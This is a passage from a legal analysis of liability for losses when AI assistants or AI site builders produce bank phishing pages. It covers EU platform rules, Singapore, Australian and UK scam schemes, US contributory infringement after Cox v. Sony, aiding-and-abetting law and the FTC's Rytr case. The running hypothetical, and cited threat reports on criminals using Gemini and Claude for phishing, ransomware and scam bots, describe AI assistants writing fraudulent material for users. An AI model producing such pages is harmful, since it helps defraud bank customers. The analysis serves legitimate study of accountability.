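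The counterargument is that the provider's model, not the novice, generated the code, and storing the conversation is incidental to that service. According to another recital of the DSA, the exemptions do not cover information that comes from the service provider itself. A Munich court took a similar view in November 2025, in a copyright case brought by the German music rights society GEMA. It held that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The comparison is imperfect because the lyrics came from the model's training, whereas the novice asked for a particular bank's page and may have uploaded its logo.

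In the basic case, where the assistant only writes the page, the bank's claim against the AI provider should probably fail whichever side is right about the definition. The article makes a host pay when content it stores gives rise to a payment. Ana saw the copy of the page on the site builder's server, not the one in the novice's chat history, and only a strained reading would extend the article to a private draft that someone later made into a public page.

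The regulation doesn't seem to reach such a provider in any other way. Freshfields describes a new liability for technical service providers, but it applies to firms that supply payment functions such as customer authentication. PwC Legal's *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (2026) lists the kinds of company the new framework will cover for the first time, including hosts, telecoms companies, makers of mobile devices, and the largest platforms and search engines, but it doesn't list AI providers as a separate category. An assistant that also searches the web might count as a search engine for that function, but the duties on search engines concern matters such as financial advertising and scam warnings, not writing code.

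### When the same company writes and hosts the page

Suppose the site builder's own AI wrote the novice's page and the builder published it. The case for treating the builder as a host is much stronger here, because it stores the site at the customer's request and shows it to the public, as a conventional web host does. The customer decides what the site is for, and can edit it or take it down. The builder can also delete the page as soon as it learns of the fraud, so the notice rule suits it. It would be odd if a company escaped that rule by adding an AI feature to an ordinary hosting business.

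The main argument against applying the hosting exemption is again that the page isn't information "provided by" the customer. The Court of Justice has also held that the exemption protects only a neutral service. In L'Oréal v eBay (2011), it said that a marketplace could lose the exemption by helping sellers optimise the presentation of their offers or by promoting them. An AI site builder may do more than that, writing every word and choosing the layout. But the court was concerned with help that gives a company knowledge of the content or control over it, and a fully automatic process may give the builder's staff no knowledge of the page.

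If the builder is a host, it has the DSA exemption, but a bank can claim from it once it ignores a notice. If it isn't a host, neither Article 78(1a) nor the exemption applies, so it would face any claim under national law without that protection. A builder that defeats a bank's claim by persuading a court that it is not a host may therefore be unable to rely on the exemption when Ana sues for negligence.

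Courts will probably treat the builder as a host for the site as a whole, because the customer decided to publish the site and storing it is a substantial part of the service. They may be less willing to treat the builder as a host for material the customer never requested. If the customer asked only for a simple login page and the AI added a box for the visitor's one-time code, the builder would find it hard to describe that box as information the customer provided.

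### Before and after the notice

In this example, the new regulation applies and the builder counts as a host. The page goes online on Monday. Ana follows the link that afternoon, believes she is dealing with her bank, and transfers 10,000. On Tuesday her bank sends the builder a notice with the page's address, but the builder leaves the page up until Friday. On Thursday Ben enters his card details on it, and thieves spend 2,000.

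Ana's bank has to give her the impersonation refund if she qualifies. According to one recital, that refund covers fake websites that mirror the bank's real one. Her bank can't recover the 10,000 from the builder, because the builder didn't know about the page on Monday. Ben's bank also has to refund him, but it has a claim against the builder, which by Thursday had known about the page for two days. Ben's bank can rely on the notice from Ana's bank, but it would still have to prove that the thieves got Ben's details from this page rather than another.

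Ana's bank could argue that the builder knew earlier, because its AI processed the novice's request on Monday and produced a copy of a real bank's page, so the company had the facts in its own records. That would be hard to prove. The Court of Justice held in a 2021 case about YouTube that a platform's general awareness of illegal uploads is not enough, and that it must know about specific content. A log that nobody has read is poor evidence of such knowledge. The bank would have a much stronger case if an automated filter had flagged the page on Monday morning and an employee had seen the alert and closed it.

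If the builder had instead removed the page within an hour or two of Tuesday's notice, neither bank would have a claim against it, even though its AI wrote the page. The regulation makes the host pay for leaving the page online, so it gives the builder little reason to stop its AI from producing such pages.

A notice also covers only a particular page, and phishing groups such as Outsider spread each site over many addresses. If the novice asks the AI for a new version on Wednesday and publishes it at a new address, Ben's bank may have to show that the builder also knew about that page. The bank could reasonably argue that a diligent company would have checked the novice's account after the first notice, but the DSA does not clearly require this. The argument will matter more as AI makes replacement pages quicker to produce.

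### Singapore, Australia and the UK

| | Who may have to pay | In what order | Are AI providers included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from about autumn 2028 | Banks, and hosts that knew of the content | The bank refunds the customer, then claims from the host | Only if they also host the page |
| Singapore | Banks, larger e-wallet firms and mobile networks | The bank if it breached its duties, otherwise the network if it breached its own, otherwise the victim | No |
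| Australia | Banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms, once the government designates them | No fixed order | Not as such |
| UK | The sending and receiving banks | Half each | No |

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in effect since 16 December 2024, covers phishing in which the victim enters account credentials on a fake page and a thief uses them to make a payment. Suppose Ben had been in Singapore when he typed his online banking password into the novice's page. His bank would bear the entire loss if it had breached any of its listed duties, such as sending real-time alerts about outgoing payments. If the bank had met its duties but his mobile network had breached its own, such as filtering out texts with known malicious links, the network would pay. If both had complied, Ben would bear the loss unless he could recover it another way.

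This scheme is attractive because nobody needs to argue about percentages or find out who made the page. But its coverage is narrow. Ana would get nothing because she sent the money herself, and the scheme doesn't cover site hosts or social networks. Singapore deals with online platforms under a separate law, the Online Criminal Harms Act, which relies on government directions and penalties.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, is much broader as written. It requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and it lets victims seek compensation from a company whose breach caused their loss. Refunds are not automatic. Ana would first complain to the companies involved and could then go to an independent complaints body, which could divide the loss between, say, her bank and the social network that ran the advertisement.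 She could also sue for damages.

The Australian duties bind a sector only after the government designates it. Ministers chose banks, telecoms companies, social media, paid search advertising and direct messaging as the first sectors. In late 2025, the government planned to start designating them in mid-2026, with detailed codes to follow. AI assistants and site builders are not on the list, but the government could add them without a new Act of Parliament, so Australia can include AI providers more easily than Singapore or the EU can.

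British banks have long complained that they pay for scams that begin on other companies' services. Governments have preferred voluntary commitments to making those companies contribute to refunds. Large technology firms signed one such commitment, the Online Fraud Charter, in November 2023. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for breaching its duties on illegal content, including fraud. None of that money would go to Ana or her bank. If a British site builder ignored a notice about the novice's page for a week and Ana then lost her £10,000, the two banks would still share her refund. They would need an ordinary legal claim to get any of it back from the builder.

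## Is an AI provider a contributory infringer when users copy a brand?

The novice's page copies a bank's name, logo and design, so the bank can sue the novice for infringing its trademarks and copyright. American law also lets the bank sue some of the companies that helped the novice, under a form of secondary liability called contributory infringement. The AI provider is an obvious target because its assistant wrote the page.

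Ana and Ben can't bring this claim. The Copyright Act gives the right to sue to copyright owners, and a contributory trademark infringer is liable to the trademark's owner. Any money from the AI provider would go to the impersonated bank. That could still affect who bears the loss if the same bank has already refunded a customer. Suppose the page copied Ben's bank, which refunded most of his 2,000. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) quotes the leading trademark case, which makes a contributory infringer responsible for "any harm done as a result of the deceit". The bank could argue that this harm includes the refund, but a court might well reply that trademark law compensates for damage to a brand, not for banking losses. If the page imitated a toll agency, neither the agency nor the bank could make this argument, because the agency owns the trademark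 and Ben's bank paid the refund.

### Sony, Grokster and Cox

The Copyright Act doesn't mention contributory infringement, so the rules come from court decisions. In Sony v. Universal (1984), two film studios sued the maker of the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because viewers used it to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that selling copying equipment isn't contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses, and recording a programme to watch later was one.

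MGM v. Grokster (2005) concerned companies that gave away file-sharing software, which people used mostly to copy music and films. The software had lawful uses too, but the Court held that a company is liable if it sets out to promote infringement. As evidence that these companies had done so, the Court noted that they had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that closed after losing in court. They had also made no effort to filter out infringing files, and their advertising income grew with use. The Court added that a lack of filters would not be enough by itself. This helps an AI provider that has weak safety filters but never encouraged anyone to copy a bank's brand.

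Lower courts applied a broader rule from 1971, under which a company was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Cox v. Sony, decided on 25 March 2026, seems to have ended that practice.

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share copied music. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court agreed that Cox was a contributory infringer because it had kept serving customers it knew would infringe, but ordered the damages reassessed.

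The Supreme Court reversed. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, as in Grokster, or that the service was "tailored to infringement", with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox's knowledge of the infringement and its failure to do more were not enough, because it had not encouraged infringement and internet access has lawful uses.

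All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected that the majority had ruled out other common-law theories, such as aiding and abetting, that earlier decisions had left open, and had done so without a meaningful explanation. She warned that an internet provider could now sell a connection to every infringer who wanted one without liability. She would have ruled for Cox because the notices identified only a connection, so Cox couldn't know who in a household or a hospital would infringe next.

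Ochoa prefers her approach and criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. Sony had no further contact with people who bought a recorder, whereas a service provider can cut off a user after learning what that user is doing. *Getting Online Copyright Right*, a commentary in the George Washington Law Review, defends the decision as a workable standard that cleaned up a confused body of law. The new rule is easier to apply, but it gives very little weight to a provider's knowledge, which can be extensive for AI providers.

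### Trademark law has a different test

Trademark law probably matters more than copyright for a phishing page. Copyright can protect a bank's photographs, text and original artwork, but not its name or a very simple logo. The name and logo do the most to persuade Ana that she is on her bank's website.

The test for contributory trademark infringement comes from Inwood v. Ives (1982). Generic drug makers had sold capsules that looked like a branded drug, and some pharmacists put them in bottles labelled with the brand name. The Supreme Court said that a manufacturer is liable if it intentionally induces someone to infringe a trademark, or if it keeps supplying its product to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing.

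Courts disagree about how much the supplier has to know (Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues, *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications*, 2026). In Tiffany v. eBay (2010), the federal appeals court in New York required knowledge of particular listings or sellers, so eBay's general awareness that people sold fake Tiffany jewellery on its site wasn't enough. Other courts have held flea-market operators and landlords liable when they knew that counterfeiting was widespread on their premises and did nothing. Courts broadly agree that a company can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding knowledge of infringement.

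The Supreme Court didn't mention Inwood in Cox, and the two decisions are hard to reconcile. Ochoa points out that the standard the Court rejected in Cox is almost identical to the one it adopted in Inwood. Bernstein and colleagues think it very likely that knowledge and inaction are no longer enough for liability in trademark law either. They argue that both doctrines grew out of the same common law, and note that the Court described the trademark test in 1984 as narrower than the copyright test, whereas after Cox it is broader. But in the same 1984 passage, the Court refused to use the trademark test in a copyright case because of "fundamental differences" between the two fields, and a judge who wants to keep the doctrines separate can rely on that.

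Ochoa predicts the appeals courts will split on the question. On 22 July 2026 a federal court in Washington dismissed a contributory trademark claim against a landlord and said it didn't need to decide whether Cox applied. For now the bank can rely on Inwood, since lower courts must follow a Supreme Court decision until the Supreme Court overrules it. But a judge could use Cox as a reason to read "reason to know" narrowly.

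### How much does an AI provider resemble Cox?

Cox could point to the internet's many lawful uses, and the provider of a general assistant can make a similar argument. Some of the largest AI copyright plaintiffs have given up their contributory claims. The New York Times dropped its claim against OpenAI in June, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). In August, Judge Sidney Stein permanently dismissed claims by the Times and other publishers that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to their users' infringement, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reported. The publishers had already given up those claims against OpenAI, so the orders are better evidence of how lawyers read Cox than of how a court would apply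 it to a chatbot.

A plaintiff may do better by challenging one feature instead of the whole product. In a case against the chip company NVIDIA, authors complained about scripts that allegedly helped customers download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA answered that its AI development platform had many lawful uses. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that the judge looked only at the scripts, which allegedly had no purpose except to speed up infringement, and let the claim continue under both Cox routes.

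A bank could look for a similar feature in an AI site builder. The provider could probably defend a button that copies any page from its web address, because companies use such tools to rebuild their own old sites. It would have a much harder time defending a built-in template that pairs a bank's login screen with a box for one-time codes and forwards whatever visitors type to an anonymous chat account.

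The comparison with Cox is weaker when it comes to knowledge, because Cox knew which account had a suspicious connection, while an AI provider can generally read both the request and the page its assistant wrote in reply. In *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability*, Beach, Getzelman and Webb expect copyright owners to cite this difference to argue that the Cox decision doesn't protect AI companies.

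In October 2025, before Cox, a judge allowed music publishers to pursue a contributory copyright claim against Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that the claim survived because Anthropic's guardrails let it analyse users' prompts and Claude's answers, which allegedly alerted it to the infringement. Under that reasoning, a provider that looked for abuse increased its own legal risk. Under Cox, such knowledge doesn't create copyright liability by itself. Providers can therefore monitor users with less copyright risk, but copyright law also gives them less reason to act on what they find. Under Inwood, that knowledge still counts towards contributory trademark liability.

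The developer of an open-weight model is closer to Sony in 1984, because it cannot see users' requests or close their accounts. It is also hard to say that the developer "continues to supply" someone who has already downloaded the model, as Inwood requires.

### Does writing the page make the provider a direct infringer?

The comparison with Cox is weakest on who makes the copy. Cox carried files that other people had copied, while an assistant produces the copied page itself. So the bank could argue that the AI provider infringes its copyright directly. Direct infringement doesn't require knowledge or intent, so Cox wouldn't apply to this claim.

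AI companies argue that the user makes the copy. American courts look for "volitional conduct", roughly an act that causes the copying rather than merely owning the machine that does it. In Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings (2008), a cable company let customers record programmes on its central equipment, and an appeals court held that the customer who gave the command made the copy. Spencer West's *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* reports that Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, relies on that decision against newspapers that have sued it. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that the company says any infringing answers result from users' queries and not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity".

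The legal scholar Pager takes the opposite view. He thinks the company's decision to assemble the library of works from which the system draws its copy is enough of a volitional act to make it directly liable. A decision in May 2026 gives this side some support. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. had sued MiniMax, whose Hailuo service makes images and short videos from written prompts. The judge let them pursue a direct claim over images of their characters, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). The studios alleged that the images often contained costumes and background details that the prompt hadn't specified, which would make it harder to argue that the user chose everything in them. But the judge decided only that the allegations were plausible, so MiniMax can still contest them.

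The provider's liability for the novice's page may depend largely on where the bank's design came from. If the novice uploaded a screenshot and asked for the same page, the assistant acted much like the cable company's recorder, and Pager's argument doesn't fit because the user supplied the original. If the novice typed only the bank's name and the assistant reproduced the bank's artwork from its training data, the provider would find it harder to put all the responsibility on the user.

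Even then, the bank would have to show that the assistant copied something copyright protects. Newly written code for a plain login form in the bank's colours might not meet that test. If the assistant did copy protected material, the bank could ask for statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss but usually require the bank to have registered the work in time. The highest award, $150,000 per work, is available only for wilful infringement.

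A direct trademark claim looks weak when the assistant only drafts the page. Infringement generally depends on likely confusion, and the novice, the only person who sees the draft, knows it doesn't come from the bank. Owners of famous trademarks can sue for dilution, the weakening of a well-known mark, without proving confusion. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes Judge Stein's December 2025 decision to let a dilution claim over AI output go ahead. The publisher, Ziff Davis, later dropped the claim, so the case won't settle whether such claims can succeed. An AI site builder that also publishes the page is more exposed to direct claims because it shows the copied brand to the public.

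### Three AI providers

A bank's chances of proving contributory infringement vary a good deal with the provider's conduct.

| Provider | Copyright claim | Trademark claim |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant, no notice of the user | Very weak | Weak, unless the court accepts general knowledge |
| Told about a specific abusive account, but leaves it open | Weak under Cox, though one trial court let a similar claim proceed | Strong under Inwood |
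| Marketed for copying other companies' sites | Strong if the marketing clearly encourages infringement | Strong on the same condition |

Gemini's role in the Outsider fraud fits the first row. The tutorials allegedly came from the criminals, so they are evidence of inducement by the criminals, not by Google. Google's general knowledge of the misuse isn't enough under Tiffany. A court that followed the flea-market cases might also ask whether a provider that knew about widespread phishing took reasonable steps against it, and Google would point to the safeguards it added.

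The bank might also try vicarious liability, which Cox did not address. It would have to show that the provider could control the infringer and profited directly from the infringement. A provider can close a user's account, so it may have enough control. Direct profit is harder to show if the novice pays the same monthly subscription as everyone else. The appeals court in Cox rejected the music companies' vicarious claim because subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online.

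For the second row, suppose the bank traces three fake pages to one account and tells the AI provider. The provider leaves the account open, and the novice uses it to make a fourth page, which Ana visits. A literal reading of *Cox* protects the provider from a copyright claim. But on 31 March 2026, six days after *Cox*, a California judge let a photographer's claims against Twitter continue because it allegedly ignored more than 100 notices about specific images. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the judge distinguished *Cox* because the company in that case had at least tried to discourage infringement. That distinction is debatable, because the Supreme Court didn't say that a company induces infringement if it does nothing and sends no warnings. Cox's warnings only helped show that it hadn't encouraged anyone to infringe.

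The trademark claim is much stronger. The provider kept supplying its assistant to a user it knew was infringing, which is almost exactly what Inwood describes. The claim should survive even if courts require actual knowledge rather than "reason to know". To defeat it, the provider would need to persuade a court that Cox has replaced the knowledge test altogether. It could also argue that it didn't control the infringing website, since some courts require a service provider to have direct control over the means of infringement.

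The bank may struggle to send a useful notice. It can see the fake page, but the page rarely shows which assistant wrote it, let alone which account the novice used. The bank could send the code to several AI providers and ask them to search their records, but Inwood doesn't clearly require them to. The novice can also open another account in a few minutes.

The third provider is the easiest to hold liable because its own advertising is evidence of intent. In the MiniMax case, the judge also allowed the contributory claim because the company had used the studios' characters to advertise what Hailuo could do. The law firm Offit Kurman adds that MiniMax sponsored tutorials on making clips with those characters. An AI site builder that showed customers how to reproduce a well-known bank's login page would be in a similar position. In Gucci v. Frontline (2010), a trademark suit over sales of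 counterfeit goods, the court allowed an inducement claim against a company that allegedly advertised its card-processing connections in a way that signalled they were useful to counterfeiters, but not against a card processor that hadn't courted the seller.

Vaguer marketing is harder to judge. In Hikma v. Amarin, a 2026 patent decision that relied on Cox, the Supreme Court said implicit encouragement can be enough, but only if it is "clear" to the audience and "affirmative". MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026) reports that Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, was using that language against Disney and Warner Bros. in August 2026. The slogan "clone any website" might not meet the standard, because many customers want to copy a site they own. A service that openly offered copies of bank login pages could not make that argument,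 but its owners would probably be as hard to find as the people behind Outsider.

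## Can an AI provider be liable for aiding a fraud it did not intend?

A person who loses money to a fraud can sue anyone who knowingly helped to commit it, a claim called aiding and abetting. Ana can bring this claim herself, whereas the trademark claim belongs to the bank whose name the novice copied. A helper who loses the case may have to pay for the whole loss. An AI provider will usually defeat the claim, because it knows that some of its users are fraudsters but not which ones. Its defense is much weaker once its staff learn what a particular user is doing and the assistant keeps working for that user.

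### The three elements

In the United States, Ana's claim would come under state law, and the details vary by state. In New York, she would have to prove that there was a fraud, that the AI provider knew of it, and that the provider gave the fraud substantial assistance.

The fraud itself is easy to show, because the novice plainly deceived Ana to get her money. She must prove what the novice did, but she doesn't have to find them or win a case against them first.

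The victim also has a reasonable argument that the provider assisted the fraud, since the novice can't program and the phishing page was therefore a large contribution. The provider would reply that the novice could have rented a phishing kit instead. That reply is weak, because a getaway driver is liable even if the robbers could have taken a taxi. A more important reply is that the text message and the receiving account did as much to cause the loss, because courts also ask whether the help was a sufficiently direct cause.

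Ana will probably fail to prove that the provider knew about the fraud. New York courts require actual knowledge, not just warning signs that should have made the defendant suspicious. Some other courts require less. In Halberstam v. Welch (1983), a woman had lived for five years with a burglar, keeping his accounts and typing letters for his sales of stolen goods. He killed a man during a burglary. A federal appeals court in Washington held her liable for the death, although she wasn't there and hadn't planned it, because she knew enough about how he made his living. Ordinary office work can therefore count as substantial assistance if the helper knows what it is for.

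### Companies that serve everyone

FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Defines Limits of Social Media Company Liability* explains that Congress later chose Halberstam as the model for lawsuits over terrorism. One such lawsuit was Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). The family of Nawras Alassaf, whom an ISIS gunman killed in an Istanbul nightclub, sued several social media companies. The family alleged that ISIS used the platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies knew this and did too little about it.

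The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It said that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had dealt with ISIS on the same terms as with more than a billion other users. The family pointed out that the platforms' algorithms had recommended ISIS material, but the same algorithms sorted everybody's material. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the Court as "leery" of imposing liability for "mere passive nonfeasance", meaning a failure to act.

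Two years later the Court applied the same reasoning to physical goods. In Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (2025), Mexico accused seven American gun manufacturers of helping dealers sell weapons illegally to traffickers who supplied drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over the criminal misuse of their products, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had taken part in the dealers' crimes. The Court accepted that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it, but it ruled unanimously against Mexico.

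The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Kagan's opinion, which draws three principles from earlier cases. A helper is normally liable only for assisting a specific wrong, and liability for a whole category of wrongs requires "pervasive, systemic, and culpable" assistance. Failing to act seldom counts as assistance unless the defendant had a separate duty to act. And a merchant who sells to the public does not become an accomplice merely by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

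Her example of a seller who did cross the line was a mail-order pharmacy, Direct Sales, whose conviction the Court upheld in 1943. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which is at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, after the authorities had warned it that doctors were buying from it for illegal purposes.

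Neither modern decision binds a state judge hearing Ana's case, because each interpreted a federal statute. Justice Jackson also wrote in Taamneh that different facts might lead to different conclusions. But the Court took its principles from the common law, which the states share, so an AI provider's lawyers will rely on both decisions. Together with Cox, they make it very hard to sue a general-purpose service merely because it knew some of its users were breaking the law. If Google's role in the Outsider fraud was only to offer Gemini to everyone while knowing some people used it for phishing, a victim's aiding claim should fail.

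### Does it matter that the assistant wrote the page?

Ana's best answer to Taamneh, like the bank's answer to Cox, is that the assistant produced the page itself. Her complaint therefore goes beyond the provider's failure to stop someone. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has made a similar point about chatbots and violent crime, saying "AI is not a silent tool", according to MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026).

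The provider is also closer to the wrongdoer than the gun makers were. The gun makers sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico couldn't name the dealers it complained about. A provider that runs its own assistant deals directly with the novice. Transnational Litigation Blog suggests that courts may treat banks differently from social networks because banks know more about their customers. The same could be true of AI providers, at least for the content of a conversation.

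The provider can reasonably reply that its assistant writes pages for everyone on the same terms, just as the recommendation algorithms sorted everyone's posts. It gave the novice none of the special treatment that Direct Sales gave its doctor. And a page that collects logins is legal for most people to have and use, as the rifles in Smith & Wesson were.

The assistant wrote the page, which probably lets Ana overcome the objection that the provider merely failed to act, but it doesn't prove that the provider knew about the fraud. Suppose the novice had hired a freelance web designer instead. If the novice said the page was for the bank's marketing department, and the designer believed it, the designer would not be liable for aiding the fraud despite having written every line. If the novice asked for a box for one-time codes and said the bank mustn't find out, the designer would be at serious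 risk of liability. An assistant can receive that second request without any person reading it.

### What does the provider know?

The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. There is much less law on whether a company knows what its software has processed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot gave a passenger. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* predicts more decisions of that kind. But the passenger claimed that the airline had been careless, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether the airline knew what the chatbot had said.

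Singapore's highest court came closer to the question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that two computer programs had made at prices far from the market rate. The majority judged what one side knew by looking at its programmer's state of mind. This test works for software that follows fixed rules, but it would rarely help Ana, because nobody who trained a general assistant was thinking of her bank or of the novice.

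So Ana would look for better evidence. Most large providers run classifiers, programs that score conversations for signs of abuse. A flag shows that the company's system rated a conversation as suspicious, but it may not show much more. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests for a web page comes from a phisher, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 95 from phishers and almost 10,000 from honest users, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises with any crime that is rare among users.

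A provider can't safely ignore its flags, though, because wilful blindness counts as knowledge here, as it does in trademark law. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to deliberately avoid learning it. A backlog of unread flags probably doesn't meet that test, but telling staff not to open flags from paying customers might well.

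An employee's review is much stronger evidence of the provider's knowledge, depending on what the employee saw. A sign-in page with a bank's logo could be a contractor's work for the bank. But if the code also sends each password to an anonymous chat account, a trained reviewer should have little doubt that it is meant for fraud. If the reviewer closes the case and the assistant then improves the page at the novice's request, Ana can argue that the provider knew of this fraud and helped with it.

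Providers also publish reports on the misuse they find. In August 2025 Anthropic published a threat report on criminals who had used Claude. One, who appeared to have little skill of their own, used it to build ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and sold it for $400 to $1,200. Another ran a Telegram bot for romance scammers, which had more than 10,000 users a month and offered Claude as one of its models. Anthropic said it had banned accounts involved in the abuse.

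Ana could use a report like this to show that the provider understood the danger, which may help in a negligence claim, but it is weak evidence of aiding and abetting. It puts the provider in the position of the gun makers, who knew that some dealers were crooked. The provider has also closed the accounts the report describes, which is the opposite of assistance. The report would be more damaging if the same criminal came back under a new name and the provider's staff recognised the method but let the account run.

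The case for liability is clearest when the provider leaves an account open after a complaint, which is also what gave the bank a strong trademark claim. If an employee confirms that the novice made the reported page, and the assistant then writes another page that deceives Ana, the provider has helped after learning of the fraud. If Ana had lost her money to the earlier page, her claim would fail because the provider must know about the fraud when it helps.

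Even then, Ana might lose. The provider could argue that it kept offering an ordinary service on ordinary terms and did not want the novice to succeed, which might be enough to avoid liability under the strictest reading of Smith & Wesson. Direct Sales had also received warnings, but it had pushed its customer to buy more. In a state that requires only actual knowledge and substantial assistance, Ana should have a good case because she wouldn't have to show that the provider wanted the fraud to happen.

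A current case may show how judges approach these questions. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow was still contesting OpenAI's defences in October 2026. A loss for OpenAI would not necessarily help Ana, because a novice who asks for a bank page usually reveals less than someone who discusses an attack.

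### Rytr and the Federal Trade Commission

A regulator may be able to act with less proof of the provider's knowledge than Ana would need. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its "means and instrumentalities" theory, a company breaks the law if it gives others the means to deceive the public. The FTC used this theory against an AI writing service in 2024 but later reversed its position.

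Rytr sold a package of more than 40 AI writing tools, one of which wrote customer reviews. In a September 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that this tool added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed. If a user entered only the name of a shampoo and got back a review saying that it cured a rash in three days, anyone who published the review would be deceiving readers unless the claim happened to be true. According to the FTC's case summary, some subscribers had produced hundreds of reviews and others tens of thousands. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the FTC concluded in its complaint that the tool's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews. The FTC also accused Rytr of an unfair practice, alleging that the service was likely to fill the market with such reviews.

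Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned it from offering any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose. Two of the five commissioners dissented. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) stresses that Rytr's package had many other uses, and argues that the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since people can use those to write false advertisements.

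Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the agency set the order aside. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites the White House's plan to remove burdens on AI companies, but it also finds that the complaint never described a violation. It lists three situations in which the theory still applies:

1. A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
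2. The product or service is inherently deceptive.
3. The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the particular customer will use the product to deceive people.

Rytr didn't fit the first, according to the FTC, because the complaint didn't allege that Rytr itself had created deceptive material. That is debatable, since Rytr's software wrote the reviews. The FTC treated the text as the customer's work, and an AI provider would want it to treat the novice's page the same way. Rytr didn't fit the second because an editable first draft of a review has honest uses. On the third, the complaint mentioned customers who had produced a great many reviews but didn't allege that Rytr knew or should have known they were deceiving people, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

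The 2024 majority had a fair point about invented details, which the pencil comparison doesn't answer, because a pencil doesn't make up details such as a rash. The dissenters were right that the complaint had little evidence of actual deception. Ana's phishing case differs on both points. Her page certainly went online and deceived someone, but an assistant that writes web pages has far more honest uses than a tool that invents customers' experiences.

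An account left open after a complaint would fit the FTC's third situation well. "Reason to know" is also easier to prove than the actual knowledge that Ana would have to show in New York. In February 2024 the FTC proposed applying this test expressly to companies, including AI platforms, whose services help people impersonate businesses or government bodies. The agency's current leaders seem unlikely to interpret the test broadly. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) quotes the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau as saying that the agency shouldn't condemn a technology simply because somebody could misuse it. No court reviewed the reversal, because Rytr consented to it, so a future commission could change the agency's position again.

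The FTC could investigate an AI company's safeguards without returning to the Rytr theory. It could ask whether the company misled its own customers about safety, which has no bearing on whether the company helped the novice. The investigation would matter to Ana's case if the FTC found records showing that staff knew about particular fraudsters. She can't sue under the FTC Act herself, but she could try to get the same records for a claim under state law.

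### Could prosecutors charge the provider?

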